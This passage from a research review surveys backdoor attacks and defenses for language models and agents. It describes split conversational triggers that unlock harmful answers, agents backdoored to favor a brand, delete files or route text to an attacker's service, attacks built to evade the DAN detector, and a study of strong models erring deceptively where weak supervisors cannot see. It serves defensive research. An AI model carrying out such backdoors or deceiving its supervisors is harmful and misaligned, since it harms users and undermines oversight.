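The defender must be able to edit the model's embeddings to build the added word. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists RAP among defenses suited to a "black-box setting", but someone who can only send texts to a company's model and read the answers could not use it. Other researchers have since looked for methods that need less access. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), for instance, examines whether the reasons a language model gives for its classifications can reveal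 a backdoor.

RAP also needs the model's probabilities, since a fall from 0.97 to 0.79 leaves the label unchanged. It is therefore a method for classifiers and doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot that writes long answers. The defender also has to know which label the attacker is likely to want. If she doesn't, Yang and colleagues suggested repeating the procedure for every label. RAP only rejects inputs, so the backdoor remains in the model, a weakness that *MBTSAD* (2025) attributes to detection methods in general.

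The need for clean data was a problem in practice. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and elsewhere, tested each defense with only 16 clean examples per class. With thresholds chosen for a 5% FRR, RAP missed between 19% and 93% of poisoned inputs, depending on the dataset and attack. The researchers suggested that there were too few examples to train a good RAP word.

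### Triggers missing from the original tests

Yang and colleagues tested RAP against SOS, their own attack with several trigger words, only in the few-shot experiment, where RAP's FAR was between 29% and 64%. RAP did about as badly against single rare words in the same experiment, with FARs between 25% and 64%, so we can learn little about SOS itself from this result. It remains unclear how well RAP detects SOS when the defender has plenty of clean data. In principle, adding a word leaves all the SOS trigger words in place, so a strong SOS backdoor should resist the change, which would let RAP detect it.

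The researchers' own few-shot defense missed at most 5% of the SOS inputs. It hides random words and looks for inputs whose output then varies unusually widely. This is compatible with RAP, which looks for unusually stable outputs, because hiding words sometimes removes the trigger, while the word RAP adds leaves it intact.

Yang and colleagues discussed triggers that vary from one input to the next, such as a grammatical pattern. They argued that their analysis still applies if each trigger is treated as a draw from a range of possible triggers, but they reported no experiment to test this. They also foresaw that attackers might try to narrow the robustness gap between clean and poisoned inputs.

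Later results do not support their argument about varying triggers. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a defense ranks a random poisoned input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Across four datasets, RAP averaged about 75% for sentence triggers and 66% for rare words, but only 56% for grammatical patterns and 51% for writing styles. A trigger spread over a whole text may not dominate the prediction as a single word does, or the word RAP adds may interfere with the pattern. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that RAP and ONION failed against style and grammar triggers. In its tests, RAP failed even against sentence triggers, which it had caught easily in 2021.

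### DAN and the model's internal features

RAP uses only the change in the model's final output. DAN, a distance-based anomaly score introduced in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), uses the model's internal layers instead. It relies on the finding that poisoned inputs tend to lie far from clean ones in at least one layer. Wenkai Yang and Xu Sun also worked on this paper, but Lin did not.

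BERT processes a text in 12 layers. At each layer, it represents the special marker at the start of the text by a list of numbers, called features. The defender first computes the average features of clean examples in each class. For a new input x, she then measures the distance at layer i to the nearest class average:

Mᵢ(x) = minⱼ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)

Here fᵢ(x) is the input's features and cᵢⱼ is the average for class j. The matrix Σᵢ describes how clean features normally vary, so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where clean inputs rarely differ. Distances in different layers have different scales, so the defender uses some held-back clean examples to find the usual distance μᵢ and its spread σᵢ. The final score is

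S(x) = maxᵢ (Mᵢ(x) − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ

She rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold set on clean data. DAN takes the largest value because different attacks show up in different layers. On short movie reviews, Embedding Poisoning was almost perfectly detectable in the first layer (an AUROC of 99.9%) but much less so in the last (79%). A rare-word backdoor planted by ordinary training was nearly undetectable in the first layer and perfectly detectable from the seventh to the eleventh. When Chen and colleagues used only the last layer, they missed every input with an Embedding Poisoning trigger.

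DAN needs only one prediction and no added word, but the defender must be able to read the model's internal features. Chen and colleagues compared it with the older defenses at an FRR of about 5%. The table gives the average FAR (%) over five or six attacks on BERT.

| Test | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | 77.40 | 39.53 | 9.31 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | 27.20 | 25.09 | 13.62 | 3.12 |
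| Twitter | 36.52 | 67.69 | 18.58 | 9.47 |
| Backdoor from IMDB, fine-tuned on short reviews | 63.56 | 43.66 | 21.56 | 0.01 |
| Backdoor from Yelp, fine-tuned on short reviews | 76.91 | 56.53 | 79.06 | 0.00 |

RAP still beat STRIP and ONION in most of these tests, but its results were far worse than in the 2021 paper. Against Embedding Poisoning on IMDB, with the same kind of model and the same allowed FRR, it missed 18.75% of poisoned reviews, up from 0.46% in 2021. On Twitter the figure rose from 0.09% to 42.69%. Chen and colleagues explained that when a backdoor is weak, either because the attacker changed only one embedding or because the user fine-tuned the model afterwards, the added word lowers the model's confidence on poisoned inputs too. This fits the weakness in the earlier comparison with adversarial training, which assumed a nearly perfect attack. The size of the difference also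 suggests RAP is sensitive to details of how the attacker trains the backdoor or how the defender tunes the added word.

The defenses' performance also depended on the model. Against a sentence trigger, RAP missed 93.52% of poisoned inputs on RoBERTa and 76.09% on DeBERTa, two successors to BERT, while DAN missed 4.18% and 44.92%, respectively. Chen and colleagues also tested three attacks they had adapted to evade DAN. DAN missed at most 10.16% of the poisoned inputs in these attacks, while RAP missed between 73% and 98.75%.

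DAN in turn did worse in other researchers' tests than in its own paper. In a comparison by Yi and colleagues, its average AUROC was 86%, against 62% for RAP and 52% for STRIP. Their own method, which counts the neurons whose values are far outside their normal range, reached 96%. For sentence triggers alone, DAN averaged about 77%, barely above RAP's 75%.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, tested many defenses against one rare-word backdoor in a movie-review classifier. Without a defense, the ASR was 100%. RAP lowered it to 27.19%, STRIP to 28.62% and ONION to 63.66%. DAN lowered it to 13.13% but reduced clean accuracy by 4.65 points, compared with 0.49 for RAP.

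## 2024 to 2026: from text classifiers to chat models and agents

The models in the 2021 papers read one text and returned one label. By 2024, people were also using chat models, which hold long conversations, and agents, which search, click and buy things on a user's behalf. Lin and Wenkai Yang had both moved to Renmin University of China in Beijing, where Lin is a tenure-track associate professor. That year they studied backdoors in both chat models and agents.

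### A trigger spread over a conversation

A chat model reads the whole conversation so far before it answers. In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024), Hao, Yang and Lin used this to split a trigger across several user messages, each of which looks normal by itself.

The parts of the trigger are topics instead of fixed words. In one version, both topics are harmful requests of different kinds, and the model refuses the first but complies with the second. In the other version, the first topic is an everyday one, and the model complies with a later harmful request. If only one harmful topic comes up, the model refuses. Hao and colleagues taught it to do this by including conversations with an incomplete trigger and a safe answer, much as SOS training includes texts that lack one trigger word. They describe the case where every part appears in a single message as a direct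 extension of the 2021 stealthiness paper.

They tested two small open models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Vicuna-7B (7 billion), and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was safe. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Trigger | Model | Clean | Backdoored | After further safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmful topics | TinyLlama | 18 | 76 | 65 |
| Two harmful topics | Vicuna-7B | 12 | 94 | 72 |
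| Everyday and harmful topic | TinyLlama | 8 | 86 | 69 |
| Everyday and harmful topic | Vicuna-7B | 3 | 93 | 71 |

The backdoored Vicuna refused 96% of harmful requests when only one trigger topic was present, compared with 94% for the clean model. Testing its safety one request at a time would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

Further safety training worked much better against a trigger made of a single harmful topic. On TinyLlama, it cut that attack's ASR from 78% to 10%, because the training data contained safe answers on the same topic. Ordinary safety data is much less likely to contain a particular combination of topics. Another reason Hao and colleagues gave is that the attacker had already trained the model on similar helpful and safe conversations, so training on more of them changed its weights only slightly. Safety data from a different source lowered the ASR of the attack that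 combined topics further, but it stayed above 50%.

They also suggested that larger models may be more vulnerable, since attack success rates were mostly higher for Vicuna than for TinyLlama. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two models, which differ in more than size.

Putting the whole trigger into one message also worked, with an ASR of about 80% on two other models. But adding an everyday question to a harmful one lowered the message's similarity to the original to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Hao and colleagues gave the version that spread the trigger across messages a score of 1, because it leaves each message unchanged. This comparison ignores whether the change of topic looks odd in the conversation as a whole.

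### A defense for split triggers

In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Tong, Xu and colleagues built a similar attack, in which trigger words or names in separate messages together made the model refuse a reasonable request. With rare words as triggers, poisoning 5% of the training conversations raised the ASR above 99%. When the triggers were ordinary first names placed before the messages, ONION stopped only about half of the attacks.

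Their own defense, decayed contrastive decoding, changes how the model chooses each word of its answer. The model's intermediate layers can also be made to predict the next word, and the defense scores each candidate word x roughly as

log p_final(x) − log p_inter(x)

Here p_final is the probability from the last layer and p_inter is the probability from an intermediate one. Words that already have a high probability at the intermediate layer become less likely to be chosen. Tong and colleagues expected this to suppress the attacker's answer if the chosen layer already predicts it. They picked whichever of the last eight layers had predictions that differed most from the final ones.

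Because the subtraction also made ordinary answers worse, the method weakens it as the answer gets longer. The idea is that the first few words matter most, and that a model that has started a proper answer will usually continue it. The method needs no extra model, and its computation grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

Tong and colleagues reported that the defense could reduce the ASR from 89% to 3%, and the abstract gives a lowest ASR of 0.35%. However, the attacker in these tests wanted the model to produce one fixed refusal sentence. The harmful answers in Hao and colleagues' attack have no fixed opening, so the defense may work less well against them.

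### How an agent works

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) turned to agents in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results before it answers. Lin was a corresponding author of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

The user gives the agent a request q. At each step i, the agent writes a thought about what to do and takes an action, such as a search. It then receives an observation oᵢ, such as the search results. Since the action usually follows directly from the thought, Yang and colleagues wrote the two together as taᵢ:

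taᵢ ~ π_θ(taᵢ | q, ta₍<ᵢ₎, o₍<ᵢ₎) and oᵢ = O(taᵢ)

Here π_θ is the model's probability distribution over thoughts and actions, given the request and all earlier steps. O is the environment, such as a shopping site, which responds to the action. The last step, ta_N, contains the final answer.

The attacker trains the agent on a mixture of honest and poisoned records of such steps. For the poisoned ones, training searches for weights θ that maximize the average of

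π_θ(ta₁ | q) × π_θ(ta₂ | q, ta₁, o₁) × … × π_θ(ta_N | q, ta₍<N₎, o₍<N₎)

Every thought and action has its own factor in this product, so the attacker can alter any of them, whereas a text classifier's only output is the label.

### Three forms of attack

Yang and colleagues call an attack a Query-Attack when the trigger is in the user's request. In their example, a user asks an online shopping agent for sneakers, and the backdoored agent adds "Adidas" to its first search and considers only that brand. The bad behavior can also start later. An agent asked to delete one file might first look through the directory as usual and then delete everything in it.

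In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in something the agent reads while working. The shopping agent searches for sneakers normally, but if Adidas sneakers appear in the results, it buys a pair without checking whether another brand fits the request better. Inspecting the user's request would not reveal this attack, because the request contains no trigger.

A Thought-Attack changes the intermediate steps and leaves the final answer correct. For example, an agent with several translation services might always use the one the attacker chose. The user receives a good translation, but whoever runs that service can read the text.

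These attacks reverse an assumption of the 2021 stealthiness paper, which treated it as a flaw if ordinary users set off the backdoor, because they might notice and report it. Here the attacker wants ordinary shoppers to set it off, since each one brings in money. A high false triggered rate is therefore not a weakness in itself, and secrecy depends on whether users find the agent's behavior suspicious.

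### What the attacks achieved

All the agents in these experiments were versions of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model far weaker than the agents of 2026. The shopping data contained about 350 clean training examples. Yang and colleagues added different numbers of poisoned ones and tested each agent on 100 requests for sneakers.

| Poisoned examples | ASR, trigger in the request (%) | ASR, trigger in the search results (%) |
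|---|---|---|
| 0 (two clean agents) | 0 and 0 | 9 and 7 |
| 5 | 37 | 17 |
| 10 | 51 | 48 |
| 20 | 73 | 49 |
| 30 | 83 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 | 78 |
| 50 | 100 | 78 |

Triggers in the search results were harder for the agents to learn, but this Observation-Attack did less damage to their other abilities, such as answering questions from a database. Yang and colleagues explained that the agent's first thought stays normal, which starts the rest of the task in the right direction.

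The backdoored agents completed purchases about as often as clean ones, but they bought less suitable products. Scores for how well the purchase matched the request fell from 61.78 to 48.33 for the Query-Attack and from 54.76 to 39.98 for the Observation-Attack. In each comparison, the higher score is from a clean agent that had 50 extra honest examples. A careful shopper might notice the worse match, but a user who checked only whether the order went through would not. On requests for other products, the backdoored agents scored about as well as clean ones.

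Yang and colleagues also tried a broader trigger that covered shirts, boots and other goods the brand sells. With 50 poisoned examples, the ASR was 68% for triggers in the request and 61% for triggers in the results. The broader trigger would reach more shoppers than the narrower one, but it worked less reliably.

For the Thought-Attack, Lin and his coauthors varied the share of translation examples that used the attacker's chosen service. As the share rose, the agent used that service more often and completed tasks about as well as before. The clean agent was trained on no examples that used the service, so any honest dataset that included it would probably produce some of the same increase. The attack is a backdoor only in a loose sense, since every translation request triggers it. This makes it hard to find, because an attacker who supplies the data can use the same service in every translation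 example and still give correct translations.

Yang and colleagues tested each form of attack on only one kind of task, and all the agents followed the same pattern of thought, action and observation. They expected the results to extend to other agent designs.

### Why DAN missed the attacks

Four of the paper's six authors had worked on DAN, which detects poisoned inputs by measuring how far a model's internal features lie from those of clean examples. The paper adapts DAN to compare the agent's thoughts with normal ones and sets the detection threshold to give a false rejection rate of 5%.

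When the defender did not know which step would contain the trigger, DAN missed 95% to 96% of the Query-Attacks. When she knew the step, which is unrealistic, it still missed 82.57% or 90.83%, depending on how she computed the features. It missed every Observation-Attack in both settings. Rejecting 5% of all cases at random would miss 95% of attacks, so most of these results are no better than chance.

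The features distinguished poisoned thoughts from normal ones better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC was between 74% and 82% for Query-Attacks and between 62% and 69% for Observation-Attacks. But poisoned and normal thoughts overlapped too much for any strict threshold to separate them.

A classifier outputs one of a few labels, so the defender knows to look for the backdoor's effect in the label. An agent writes many thoughts, any of which could be the first bad one, and normal thoughts vary widely. The backdoor may add only a brand name to a long passage. Averaging the features over all the words dilutes the name's effect, and the features of the last word may hardly reflect it. RAP is also built for classifiers, but the paper did not test it.

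Yang and colleagues expected Thought-Attacks to be even harder to detect, because both the request and the final answer look normal. For now, they advised users to inspect training records carefully before using them.

### The threat since then

The agent experiments used small datasets, so 50 poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the shopping data. A study from October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the result may not hold for more complicated behavior.

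Attackers can also tamper with what surrounds a model instead of the model itself. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) compares seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or make driving decisions. It groups the attacks by whether the trigger enters through the agent's plans, memory (including documents it looks up) or tools. A trigger that enters at one step stays in the agent's context and can influence later steps. The paper uses "backdoor" more broadly than Lin's papers do, because the attacker need not have trained the model.

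The table gives their average ASRs in percent.

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58 | 77.97 | 60.28 |
| Claude | 10.43 | 54.82 | 23.07 |
| Gemini | 39.49 | 75.39 | 48.98 |
| Qwen | 35.41 | 55.45 | 54.45 |
| DeepSeek | 27.84 | 38.91 | 42.20 |

The GPT figures are average attack success rates (ASRs), which do not show by themselves that a trigger persisted through several steps of an agent's work, although the paper's abstract presents them as evidence of how often this happens. Averages also hide large differences between attacks. On coding tasks, one memory attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 86.52%, while a planning attack on the same model had an ASR of 1.04%.

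An agent could perform well and still be unsafe. The memory attack on Claude aimed to trigger destructive operations, such as deleting a database, yet the agent's accuracy rose from 75.80% without the attack to 85.40% under it. Driving agents were especially vulnerable. One planning attack had an ASR above 90% on all five open models in driving tasks, compared with less than 20% in question answering. Feng and colleagues explained that each bad driving decision changes the situation the agent faces next, so small errors build up.

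Feng and colleagues also tested whether an unusually high probability for the attacker's words, a warning sign in single-answer models, also appears in agents. The difference in probability was small and inconsistent, even when the attack worked. This agrees with the DAN result, and they concluded that defenders need to examine an agent's whole sequence of steps.

Defense research has since focused more on what agents store and reuse. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (October 2026), a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues, covers 683 papers related to agents that update their own memory, tools or working routines. A harmless note from a web page can become dangerous if the agent saves it and later treats it as a rule. Most defenses in the survey either control what enters memory, what the agent retrieves and what it may act on, or contain the damage locally.

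The survey found little evidence on repairing an agent after an attack. Blocking one bad action does not remove the stored information that caused it, and the agent may already have copied that information into other notes or routines. To test a repair, researchers therefore need to let the agent keep learning and check whether the behavior returns, and few have done this.

### Misbehavior that nobody planted

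Lin and Yang also studied a risk without a trigger or an attacker. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Yang, Shen and colleagues used a weaker model's judgments to train a stronger one to prefer harmless answers. This imitates a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers then added a conflicting goal, either helpfulness or, more artificially, a direct reward for harmful predictions. Their deception score is the share of the resulting new errors that fall in cases the strong model understands but the weak one does not. In the first set of experiments, the scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap between the two models widened, and training a medium-sized model in between lowered them somewhat. The score measures where the errors occur, so it does not show that the strong model intends to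 deceive. A stronger model also understands more cases that the weak one does not, which by itself raises the score. However, the researchers found that the score grew faster than this would explain.

### Lin's later work

Lin has continued to publish on related safety questions. His 2025 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, include one on training strong models with weak supervision, one on AI judges that favor their own answers, and one that simulates attempts to manipulate trending topics on social media. None of the eight 2026 papers on the archive's page for *Yankai Lin* is about backdoors, but several develop agent abilities that attackers could exploit, such as managing memory and calling tools.

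The 2021 and 2024 backdoor papers are clearly connected. Lin and Wenkai Yang worked on all four, the later papers cite the earlier ones, and the chat-model attack reuses the idea of training on incomplete triggers. It is unclear whether Lin planned them as a series. His home page, *Yankai Lin*, lists the two 2021 papers among dozens on other subjects, without explanation of how they relate to his later work.
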